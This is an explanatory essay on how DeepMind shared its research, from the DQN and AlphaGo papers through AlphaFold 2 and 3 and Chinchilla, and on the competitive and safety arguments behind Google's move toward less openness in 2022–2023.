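# DeepMind's publication norms and its move toward less openness in 2022–2023

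## How did DeepMind share its research before 2021?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), an article for the technology news site Sifted, reports that Google bought the lab for $400 million in 2014 and left it largely independent until April 2023, when it merged the lab with Google Brain, its other AI team. The founders aimed to build general AI, a single system able to learn many different tasks. For most of the 2010s, the lab's researchers tested their methods on games. They published the main results in Nature and Science, which was unusual in machine learning, where most papers go to conferences.

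A lab that builds such a system can share only some parts of it. If it announces only a result, such as a win over a champion, outsiders learn little more than that the feat is possible. A paper explains the method, so readers can check the reasoning and, with enough skill and hardware, write their own version, though they have to guess at anything it leaves out.

Code is the program that trains or runs the system. Having it removes most of the guesswork for outsiders, but they must still pay for training. During training, a computer adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Anyone with both the code and the weights can run the finished system immediately, look for its flaws and adapt it to other purposes. With data, such as game records or training examples, others can check the reported performance or train a rival system. A lab can also keep everything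 on its own server and let outsiders send queries to the system, but they cannot inspect it and the lab can switch it off. Publication norms are the shared expectations about which of these things researchers release, when, and in how much detail.

### The papers in Nature and Science

DeepMind shared more in its first famous paper than in any of its other game papers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* in Nature on 26 February 2015. It described the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The paper set out the training procedure line by line, listed the settings, and gave a web address for the source code, "for non-commercial uses only". DeepMind also put the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, where Ecosyste.ms' *DQN 3.0* lists it at under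 18 kilobytes. The code statement mentions no trained networks, but readers could train their own. Training on one game took 50 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed, which a university group could simulate.

AlphaGo followed a year later. It played Go, a board game with so many possible positions that older search methods had failed at it. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. The Nature paper, published on 28 January 2016, described the method at length and included the moves of all five games. Any Go player could study how the program had played, but nobody outside DeepMind could run the program.

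On 18 October 2017 DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, again with a paper in Nature. Unlike earlier versions, which had started from thousands of human games, it learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind first described AlphaZero in a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, titled *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Chess programmers who wondered about the match conditions could not replay the match under different ones because AlphaZero, unlike Stockfish, was not open source. Science published the peer-reviewed paper a year later, in December 2018, with pseudocode, which outlines a program for human readers but cannot be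 run on a computer.

DeepMind was publishing much more supporting material by the time of AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players in the video game StarCraft II. With *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) supplied pseudocode for each part of the training, a file with the network design and settings, and every game AlphaStar had played online. In their code statement, they also referred readers to the game environment, which DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, had opened to researchers in 2017, and to the 971,000 human games used in training. The statement offered neither runnable training code nor a trained agent.

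The lack of a trained agent mattered more than the lack of code, because few laboratories could have paid to repeat the training even with the original program. DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialized AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Once trained, each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card, so many StarCraft players could have had a grandmaster-level opponent at home if they had the weights.

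DeepMind published two more Nature papers in 2020. The first version of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, appeared in January with code and weights for its central neural network. DeepMind did not release the software that prepared the inputs, so outsiders could run the network on the proteins from a 2018 prediction contest but not on a protein of their own. MuZero, published in December, matched AlphaZero's play without a built-in copy of the rules. Outsiders again wrote their own version. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of the two algorithms, cites an open reimplementation by Werner Duvaud from 2019. Duvaud could start a year before the Nature paper appeared because DeepMind had already posted a preprint.

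The journals tolerated this. In 2019 Nature required authors to show editors and reviewers any new software their research depended on, but only encouraged them to make it publicly available.

### What it took to rebuild AlphaZero

The effect of the missing parts is easiest to see in Go, because several groups tried to repeat DeepMind's work and recorded the resources they needed. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero share one basic design. A neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The system plays games against itself, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network plays the next round. Self-play uses nearly all the computation, because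 the network has to evaluate hundreds of positions for each move.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, author of a Go program called Leela, worked out the bill within two days of the AlphaGo Zero announcement. In a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, reported that he had already rebuilt the full network from the paper. On that point the description was good enough. But his graphics card, one of the best that consumers could buy, needed about 9.3 seconds for a move that took DeepMind 0.4 seconds. DeepMind had generated 29 million games, and he assumed about 200 moves in each:

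29,000,000 games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

His first guess, based on the 64 graphics processors that the paper did mention, had been seven years. The enormous gap between his estimates made him ask the list whether he had missed something. He had not missed anything, because the paper gave no figure for the self-play hardware, and another member could only point him to an outside estimate of thousands of TPUs. A careful reader could therefore rebuild the network in two days without knowing the size of the experiment to within a factor of a hundred.

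Pascutto divided the work among volunteers in a project called Leela Zero. It published its code under a free license, and people downloaded a small program that played games on their home computers and uploaded the results. According to the project's description, the repository contains no weights, and anyone who obtained DeepMind's weights would immediately have a program about as strong as DeepMind's. The volunteers had to produce their own. They began with a smaller network and shorter searches, which Pascutto estimated cut the work by a factor of 32, and their program eventually reached superhuman play. They also corrected a small flaw in the published design that had made the edge of the board easier for the network to detect when it played black.

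At Facebook, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero for Go in *ELF OpenGo*, using 2,000 graphics processors for self-play and eight for training. Their main run lasted about 16 days and passed human level after nine days. For the original AlphaZero, DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 for training, and had needed eight hours to match a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

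Hardware was not the whole difficulty. Tian and colleagues list several settings that they could not find in DeepMind's papers:

- The exploration constant, which decides how readily the search tries moves it has not yet looked at much. They tested three values in shortened training runs, and 1.5 came out clearly ahead of 0.5 and 5.
- The virtual loss constant, which keeps parallel searches from crowding onto the same move. A poor choice was costly: a program with the value 0.1 won only 22% of its games against one with the value 1.
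- The size of AlphaZero's replay buffer, the store of recent games from which the network learns. They borrowed AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000 games.
- Whether the training data should follow the rule used in self-play, where the program stops varying its moves after the thirtieth and always takes the one the search favors.

An expert would eventually find sensible values for all of these, but each wrong guess wastes a training run, and very few groups could afford many runs at this scale.

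Facebook could not show that its program matched AlphaZero. The program won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, which is enough to establish superhuman strength. But Tian and colleagues call it only "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks, because they had no AlphaZero to play against. The version that beat the professionals also can't be reproduced, even by Facebook, because it was an early prototype whose code the team changed during training. The team retrained the system from scratch for the paper.

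Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not repeat the training even with the code, so it also released trained models, 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate versions of the network. It called AlphaZero more an "aspirational example" than a tool for other researchers. Facebook was a competitor, but the way people used its release supports that view. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told the company that almost every competitive professional in the country was analyzing games with its program. Leela Zero trained for a time on data from Facebook's stronger networks. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes this and compares both programs with a new one, KataGo, which learned about 50 times more efficiently than Facebook's. The Chinese company Tencent also published PhoenixGo, a program based on the AlphaGo Zero design, with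 a trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning.

In DeepMind's defense, the AlphaGo Zero paper had real scientific content, since it let a rival reach superhuman play quickly. Facebook released its first code and model in May 2018, less than seven months after the paper came out and before the AlphaZero paper had appeared in Science. But only one of the world's largest technology companies, or a large group of very patient volunteers, could make use of it.

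### What publishing gave DeepMind

Recruitment is the best documented benefit of publishing, though the testimony comes from former staff looking back in 2023, not from the people who set the policy. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at the lab, told Smith that it had hired senior researchers and asked them to "replicate an academic setting within industry". An anonymous former employee who had worked with the ethics team said DeepMind "bought academia", on the early premise that its staff would do research and not worry about making money. A lab that wanted professors and their best students in the 2010s could offer higher salaries and far more computing power than a university, but academics build careers on papers, and it would have struggled to hire them if they couldn't publish.

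The papers also brought DeepMind scientific credit without requiring it to release a working system. Facebook, Tencent and the Leela Zero volunteers all presented their programs as versions of DeepMind's invention. DeepMind could also keep ownership of what it published. Four AlphaStar authors, including Oriol Vinyals and David Silver, disclosed in the paper that they had filed a provisional patent application on its contents.

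The effect of publishing on the lab's standing inside Google is harder to establish. By Smith's account, DeepMind first turned a profit in 2020, so for its first six years under Google it was spending the parent company's money and using a great many of its chips. In return, Google could point to famous results in famous journals. Its research blog announced DQN in a post titled *From Pixels to Actions* the week the paper came out. It is reasonable to guess, though not established, that the papers protected the lab's budget or its independence.

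By 2022, DeepMind was very influential for its size. Smith reports that it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers that year, ahead of Microsoft, Stanford and Berkeley and behind only Meta and the rest of Google. The figure comes from Zeta Alpha, which makes a search engine for AI research. Smith does not state how many papers qualified as "most-cited" or how Zeta Alpha treated papers whose authors worked at several institutions, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the exact percentage.

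A citation count also covers only papers, which DeepMind shared freely. Of the seven systems it described in Nature and Science up to 2020, only DQN came with its full training code, and only the first AlphaFold came with any weights. DeepMind had seldom released working systems, so the change after 2022 has to be measured against that baseline.

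## Why did AlphaFold 2's code take seven months to appear?

AlphaFold 2 was an exception to that record, because in July 2021 DeepMind published both its code and its trained weights. Biologists had waited seven and a half months for them. Like the first AlphaFold, the program predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that form the protein chain. DeepMind entered it in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. On the contest's overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group at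 the University of Washington, scored 92.1, according to the review article *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025).

DeepMind explained the method to the other contestants in a 30-minute talk on 1 December 2020. In a Nature news story, which Portside reprinted as *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, Ewen Callaway reports that the company promised to publish a full paper and make the software available to researchers, but said little else. DeepMind gave no date. Many biologists wanted the program at once because determining one structure in the laboratory can take years. Baker's group had a further problem because prediction was its own field. If someone has solved your problem and "doesn't disclose how they did it, how do you continue working on it?" Baker asked. His colleague Minkyung Baek told Callaway that she felt she had lost her job.

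### Rebuilding the method from a talk

Baek soon found that the talk had given her plenty to try. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from it:

- The network reads the sequences of related proteins directly. Earlier programs had used statistics computed from those sequences. Related proteins hold clues to shape because two amino acids that touch tend to mutate together.
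- A mechanism called attention lets the network connect amino acids that lie far apart along the chain.
- Two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids, repeatedly pass information to each other.
- A further component adjusts the positions of the atoms themselves, and its results do not depend on which way the protein is facing.
- Training runs from end to end, so that errors in the final structure correct every part of the network.

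The talk did not explain how to connect these parts, so Baek and colleagues tried many arrangements. Their two-track network was already considerably better than the program behind their own second-place entry. They then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates that exchanges information with the other two throughout, which DeepMind had not described. AlphaFold 2 works on the coordinates only after the other two tracks have finished. The group named its program RoseTTAFold.

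On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold beat every contestant except AlphaFold 2. Its more confident predictions had an average error of 2.6 ångströms. DeepMind's 0.96 is a median over all its targets and excludes the worst-fitting 5% of each chain, so the two figures only roughly show the gap. By then, the CASP14 answers were also no longer secret. For a blind test, Baek and colleagues entered RoseTTAFold in CAMEO, which continuously checks prediction servers against newly determined structures. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold outperformed all the other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins, though AlphaFold 2 was not in the test.

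RoseTTAFold was good enough to be useful in the laboratory. Baek and colleagues used its predictions to solve structures from four sets of X-ray data for which existing models had failed. Predictions from the group's older program did not work for any of the four. RoseTTAFold also needed little computing power. For a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, it took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card after a database search of about an hour and a half, whereas DeepMind had reported using several graphics processors for days on a single CASP14 prediction.

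Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware may explain part of the remaining gap in accuracy. Their processors lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on fragments totaling 260 amino acids. Baek also told Callaway that the lab had no deep-learning engineers. A doctoral student at Oxford came to a similar view in *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a blog post written just after DeepMind's paper appeared. He had expected some deep insight about proteins to explain the secrecy, and was disappointed to find that the ideas matched those in the talk. The talk had lacked the engineering detail, which DeepMind set out at length in the paper's supplementary material. Some of that detail would have saved other groups trouble, because most of them had been experimenting with the complicated method for handling rotations that RoseTTAFold used, and DeepMind had a much simpler one.

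### What DeepMind released in July 2021

Baker's group posted its preprint in mid-June and opened a server where anyone could submit a sequence. Within about a month, some 500 people had used it on more than 5,000 proteins. On 18 June Hassabis promised on Twitter that a full paper and open-source code were coming. On 15 July DeepMind's paper appeared in Nature and Baker's in Science, and DeepMind put the AlphaFold 2 code on GitHub.

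Two accounts of that release were wrong. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge*, an article for Fortune, wrote that outside scientists would still have to train the network themselves before they could get useful predictions. The University of Washington, in an announcement carried by SciTechDaily, described RoseTTAFold as freely available "unlike DeepMind" and its method. But Jumper and colleagues list the source code, the trained weights and a prediction script in their code statement. The Oxford student had the system running within days, on a workstation graphics card and on an ordinary server without one. He tried proteins of up to 600 amino acids and got a structure every time. He could not get it to work on his laptop, and the reference databases took up 2.5 terabytes, so users needed a powerful computer but did not have to train anything.

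For companies, though, Kahn was closer to the truth. Jumper and colleagues wrote that everything was available under "an open-source license", but DeepMind had used two licenses. The code was under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, while the weights were under a Creative Commons license that forbids it. A drug company could therefore use the code but not the weights, and the code statement mentions no script for training new weights. DeepMind later removed the restriction. A copy of the repository kept by one user, Diego Alvarez, shows the old and new wording side by side, with a new weights file dated 19 January 2022. According to DeepMind's release notes, reproduced on the software-tracking site NewReleases, only the license changed, not the weights.

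Most biologists did not need to run the program. On 22 July, a week after the code appeared, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) presented predicted structures for nearly all human proteins. Experimentally determined structures had covered only 17% of the amino acids in those proteins. DeepMind shared the predictions through a public database built with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), whose *License and Disclaimer* permits academic and commercial use. This made the release as a whole much more generous than anything DeepMind had done for its game-playing systems, even with the early limit on the weights.

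### Peer review or a rival?

The simplest explanation for the wait is that DeepMind needed the time to write the paper, prepare the code and get through peer review. A less flattering explanation is that it was in no hurry until a rival released a similar program. The dates on the first page of the article by Jumper and colleagues allow a rough test. Nature received the manuscript on 11 May 2021, accepted it on 12 July and published it on 15 July:

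161 days from talk to submission + 62 days of review + 3 days to publication = 226 days

The submission date is strong evidence against the idea that Baker's group forced DeepMind to release its code. Nature received the manuscript four days before RoseTTAFold began its blind test and about a month before the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared. The Oxford student first suggested that RoseTTAFold might have pushed DeepMind into releasing its full code. He withdrew this after what he called "a reputable source" confirmed that the manuscript submitted in May already promised the code. The source is anonymous, but the claim fits what DeepMind had said in December.

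The wait wasn't long by DeepMind's standards either. The first AlphaFold competed in 2018, and its Nature paper did not appear until January 2020. Preparing the new software also took work. Lead researcher John Jumper told Callaway that the public version ran about 16 times faster than the one used in the contest.

The evidence for outside pressure comes from June and July. Hassabis's tweet came only days after the RoseTTAFold preprint, following six months in which DeepMind had given no date. Nature then published an unedited version of DeepMind's manuscript three days after accepting it, on the same day that Science published the RoseTTAFold paper. Someone at DeepMind was very probably watching Baker's group. But by 18 June Nature had had the manuscript for more than five weeks, so Hassabis already had a paper to promise. Pressure from RoseTTAFold could have shortened the last month of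 the wait and may well explain the timing of the tweet, but it can't explain the decision to write the paper.

Peer review hadn't started in the first five months, so it doesn't explain that part of the delay. DeepMind could have posted a preprint, as it had done with AlphaZero and MuZero about a year before the journals published them. Even a preprint in May would have given other groups the method two months earlier. DeepMind may have wanted to finish the work properly or to keep its lead for a while, and the public record does not show which.

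On present evidence, ordinary slowness accounts for most of the wait, though some of this could still be settled. The manuscript of 11 May would show whether DeepMind had promised the code, and on what license, before RoseTTAFold was public. Nature's editors have it, and the journal names Mohammed AlQuraishi, Charlotte Deane and Yang Zhang as three of the reviewers. Finding out whether RoseTTAFold sped up the final weeks would require DeepMind's correspondence with Nature about the publication date and internal records showing when the code was ready.

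### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

DeepMind said little about AlphaFold 2 for months before releasing the paper and code together, but it published its successor's paper first and held back the code. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented the new system in Nature on 8 May. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up many drugs. Some of the paper's authors worked for Isomorphic Labs, a London company launched in 2021 to apply DeepMind's research to biology. The company was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

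Outsiders got pseudocode and a free web server. According to Fay Lin's report in the biotechnology publication GEN, the server accepted ten requests a day at first and later twenty, for non-commercial use only. Users could choose small molecules only from a fixed list, so they couldn't test their own drug candidates. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper for Nature, had told the editors that publishing it without code would be a mistake. The journal did not show him the revised version before publication.

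Dunbrack and other scientists then wrote an open letter to Nature, which had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. They complained that even the reviewers had not received the code, despite repeated requests, and that the journal had not enforced its own policy. They also objected on practical grounds, since other groups had used AlphaFold 2's code after 2021 to build their own servers, run predictions in bulk and adapt the method to particular kinds of protein. AlQuraishi, who runs a lab at Columbia University, added that researchers had learned a great deal by studying where AlphaFold 2 failed, but could not do this with AlphaFold 3 unless they had the weights or rebuilt the system.

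Nature gave two defenses. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers biosecurity and ethical risks when deciding whether authors must release code. The journal also argued in a 22 May editorial that most research is now privately funded and never goes through peer review, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it. The second argument has some force, since a paper with detailed pseudocode is more useful than a press release. But Nature expects academics to provide their code, and AlQuraishi worried that a separate rule for companies would lower standards across the field.

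The biosecurity argument is weaker, because DeepMind did not rely on it. Jumper reportedly told the press that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risks. DeepMind's head of AI for science, Pushmeet Kohli, gave a commercial reason on the record. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) quotes him as saying that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The server's restrictions fit that reason closely, since they kept outsiders from doing what Isomorphic hoped to sell. Johnson, a doctoral student arguing for release, also points out that DeepMind handled a safety concern differently in 2023, when it published the code for AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, but withheld parts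 of the model to prevent unsafe uses.

The evidence that outside pressure moved DeepMind is much stronger here than in 2021. Soon after the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs said they were working to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. DeepMind more or less kept to that. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) dates the release to 11 November, and an *Addendum* by Abramson and colleagues, dated 27 November, added a code link to the Nature record. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. The weights were available only on request to scientists with an academic affiliation, according to an extract from Nature's report reproduced on the website Human Progress.

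DeepMind lifted the commercial restriction on AlphaFold 2's weights about six months after releasing them, but it has been stricter with AlphaFold 3. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that scientists can still get AlphaFold 3's weights only for certain non-commercial uses and "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion". Soon after the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared, AlQuraishi's group set out to rebuild the model from the published pseudocode. The group had already made OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that outsiders could train themselves. The ally in the article's title is the pharmaceutical industry, whose companies cannot use DeepMind's version of AlphaFold 3.

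## What did Hassabis and Google signal about publishing in early 2023, and why?

In December 2020, the same month DeepMind explained AlphaFold 2 to the other contestants, the lab also had a new language model called Gopher. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and a large one can then answer questions and write prose. DeepMind published its description of Gopher a year later in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which reported that Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where results could be compared.

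The December 2020 date comes from the paper's model card, a summary of what a model is and who should use it. The team collected the web pages for training in November 2020, so Gopher can't be much older than that. The wait was longer than the one for AlphaFold 2's code, though testing must have taken part of that time, since Rae and colleagues ran the model on 152 tasks and the paper has 80 authors. They kept the weights and the training text inside DeepMind, but they shared practical advice with other groups, including how to avoid a mistake of their own. To save memory, they had stored Gopher's weights in a compact number format, and they later found that many weights had stopped changing because each adjustment was too small to register.

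### The Chinchilla recipe

In March 2022 another DeepMind paper showed that the lab had spent Gopher's training budget badly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a lab with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between the size of a model and the amount of text the model reads. Researchers measure size by the number of weights, or parameters, and text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The cost of training is roughly:

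operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Gopher and its successor, Chinchilla, therefore cost about the same:

Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

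By this rule of thumb, Chinchilla's budget was 17% higher than Gopher's, but a more detailed count gave 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues treated the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla was clearly the better model, answering 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Expert forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, which made it much cheaper to run.

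Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at this design by training more than 400 smaller models and fitting a formula to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never completely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, so the best model size balances the two terms. This method and two others gave nearly the same answer, that parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion. A lab with ten times the computation should use about 3.2 times as many of each. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, and labs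 had been training ever larger models on about the same amount of text.

The comparison with Gopher isn't perfectly clean, because the team also changed the training algorithm and kept a more precise copy of the weights, and these changes helped smaller models too. But Hoffmann and colleagues compared the old and new advice directly, using about one six-hundredth of Gopher's training compute, and the new advice produced the better model. A rival could therefore test the advice with little compute before risking a large training run. Developers no longer follow the new advice literally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for a fixed training budget, and that some developers train small models on far more text so that they take less compute to run.

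Chinchilla was easier for others to use than AlphaZero, which very few readers had the resources to rebuild. Anyone already planning a large language model could apply the Chinchilla result to their next training run and get a stronger model for the same computation, if they could find enough text. They hardly needed Chinchilla's weights, which DeepMind did not release, just as it had not released Gopher's.

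### The ethics board and the "freeloaders"

In an interview that TIME published on 12 January 2023, Hassabis said DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether releasing the Chinchilla research would be unethical. The worry was that less scrupulous firms could use it to release more powerful systems without firm guardrails. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because, he said, "we weren't the only people to know" about the effect it described.

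That argument is reasonable up to a point. If other labs already knew, withholding the paper would have slowed only the labs that did not, but those might have included the less scrupulous firms. The five large models that Hoffmann and colleagues list for comparison had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 300 billion tokens, so no lab on the list had publicly acted on the finding yet. Hassabis may have known about unpublished work elsewhere. Some people who worry about AI risk thought DeepMind should not have published Chinchilla. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the lab for avoiding hype but regrets its publication of the paper.

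Hassabis then said it was time to "start thinking about the freeloaders", whom he described as "people who are reading but not contributing to that information base". He included nation states among them but declined to name any. The reporter also wrote that Hassabis suggested the industry's culture of open publishing may soon need to end, but this is a paraphrase, not a quotation.

Hassabis's complaint about freeloaders also differs from the worry that the ethics board had discussed. Even a very careful lab would be a freeloader if it published nothing. He was objecting to a lack of reciprocity, which is closer to a commercial grievance than to a fear of accidents. His remark about nation states could reflect either concern.

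Hassabis probably gave the interview before the release of ChatGPT, the event that most alarmed Google. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls interviewing him for TIME in November 2022, a few weeks before the rival lab OpenAI released the chatbot. The published article also discusses ChatGPT, so Perrigo may have gathered some of the material later. But if the freeloader remark dates from November, Hassabis was considering a less open policy before ChatGPT made the question urgent for DeepMind's parent company.

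The board that discussed Chinchilla was the Institutional Review Committee. According to TIME, its members came from all areas of DeepMind, and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired it. It met regularly and passed any disagreements to DeepMind's executive leaders, who made the final decision. The committee could therefore object to a paper on ethical grounds but could not block it against their wishes. TIME also asked Hassabis about a separate, independent ethics board that Google had reportedly agreed to when it bought DeepMind. He would neither confirm nor deny that it existed, saying it was "all confidential".

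### Google's new rule for papers

Google's own researchers got a much blunter message. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, published in early May 2023 and based on interviews with 11 current and former employees, most of them anonymous. In December 2022, after ChatGPT became an instant success, Google executives declared a "code red" to focus the company on AI. Reviews of papers on language models became stricter from then on. One former researcher said approval could require repeated, intense reviews with senior staff.

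In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, extended the restrictions at a quarterly meeting of the research division. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the Post that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. Dean reportedly said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. ChatGPT, for example, uses the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had invented and published. For years Dean had encouraged his staff to publish freely, and they had produced nearly 500 papers since 2019.

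The Post's account relies on anonymous sources, but it is detailed, and Google did not dispute it in the statement the newspaper printed. A spokesperson instead discussed the company's reviews of the AI products it launches.

Many employees welcomed the change, responding to Dean's announcement on the live stream with cheerful emoji. One who attended told the Post that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game". Some colleagues had already left for start-ups, frustrated that Google was so slow to use its own inventions. Others had joined on the promise that they could keep taking part in the scientific conversation, and the Post reports that another round of researchers left because of the publishing restrictions. Those who stayed had reason to worry that someone elsewhere would publish the same discovery while their paper waited for approval.

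Dean announced his rule to Google's research division, which included Google Brain but not DeepMind. DeepMind remained a separate company under Alphabet, Google's parent, until it merged with Google Brain on 20 April 2023. The merger made Hassabis chief executive of the new Google DeepMind and Dean its chief scientist. Hassabis had therefore spoken publicly about freeloaders before he took charge of the Google Brain researchers, who had heard Dean's announcement about two months before the merger. The Post does not report whether the rule continued in the merged unit.

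### The competitive argument

The competitive argument for secrecy is that once a method is published, rivals can learn in an afternoon what took years to develop. Brian Kihoon Lee, a Google Brain researcher laid off in January 2023, explained in a blog post why Google had kept publishing for so long despite this. He argued that publishing helps the whole field grow, which in peacetime benefits a company with a large share of it. In what he called "wartime", a company also has to care about how quickly its competitors' shares are growing.

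Hassabis used the same word about five months after ChatGPT's release, when he told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. The quotation comes from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. It is good evidence of how Hassabis saw the competition around the time of the merger, though he wasn't talking specifically about papers.

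His other interviews that year suggest the same thing. In *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), a February interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ, he admitted to some disappointment that the best language models came from brute force, through more computing power and data. If he was right, a method for using computing power well, such as Chinchilla, was among the most valuable things a lab could keep to itself. In July, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (Patel, 2023), he told The Verge's Nilay Patel that AI had entered "more of an engineering phase" that required huge resources. He called the link between ChatGPT and the merger indirect, but said that the new phase required a change in the approach to research and in how much to focus on products.

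Secrecy also has competitive disadvantages. A lab that stops publishing gives up the hiring advantage that DeepMind had gained from its papers. An inventor keeps a head start even after publishing, since rivals need time to understand and copy the work. And if a strict rule drives out the researchers who understand a method, a competitor may learn it from them, and learn it better than it could from a paper.

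### The safety argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, set out the safety case years before ChatGPT. Suppose every lab can read about the same methods. The remaining differences between labs are mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. That would be harmless for most technologies, but Bostrom thinks it could be very dangerous in the final stages of a race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities, for two reasons:

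- The leader may need to pause. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A leader with a two-year advantage can afford this, but one with a two-month advantage would have to let a less careful rival go first. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.
- Safety may make a system worse. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a lab with a comfortable lead can choose it.

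Bostrom also gives arguments for openness. Openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outside experts can find dangers that a lab has missed. Their scrutiny matters more for safety than for performance, because a lab soon notices when its system performs badly but can easily fool itself about whether the system is safe. If governments and the public know what AI can do, they have more time to prepare. He expects the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

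Bostrom therefore considers a compromise in which a lab publishes freely while advanced AI is far off, then stops as the critical stage approaches. Early papers would do little harm because their contents would have spread by that stage anyway. Hassabis's defense of publishing Chinchilla was a version of this argument. But Bostrom points out that a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not really committed to sharing anything.

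DeepMind's founders knew this debate well. Bostrom thanks Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for comments and discussion. They may not have agreed with him, but the safety argument can't have been an excuse invented after ChatGPT. According to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, a listener's notes posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hassabis later expressed a similar view, calling openness almost always good but making an exception for technology that bad actors could misuse, including general AI.

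### How to tell the two motives apart

Chinchilla can't settle which motive was stronger, because both would have been reasons to withhold it. It was useful to competitors, and it brought careless labs closer to the front. Other kinds of research separate the motives better:

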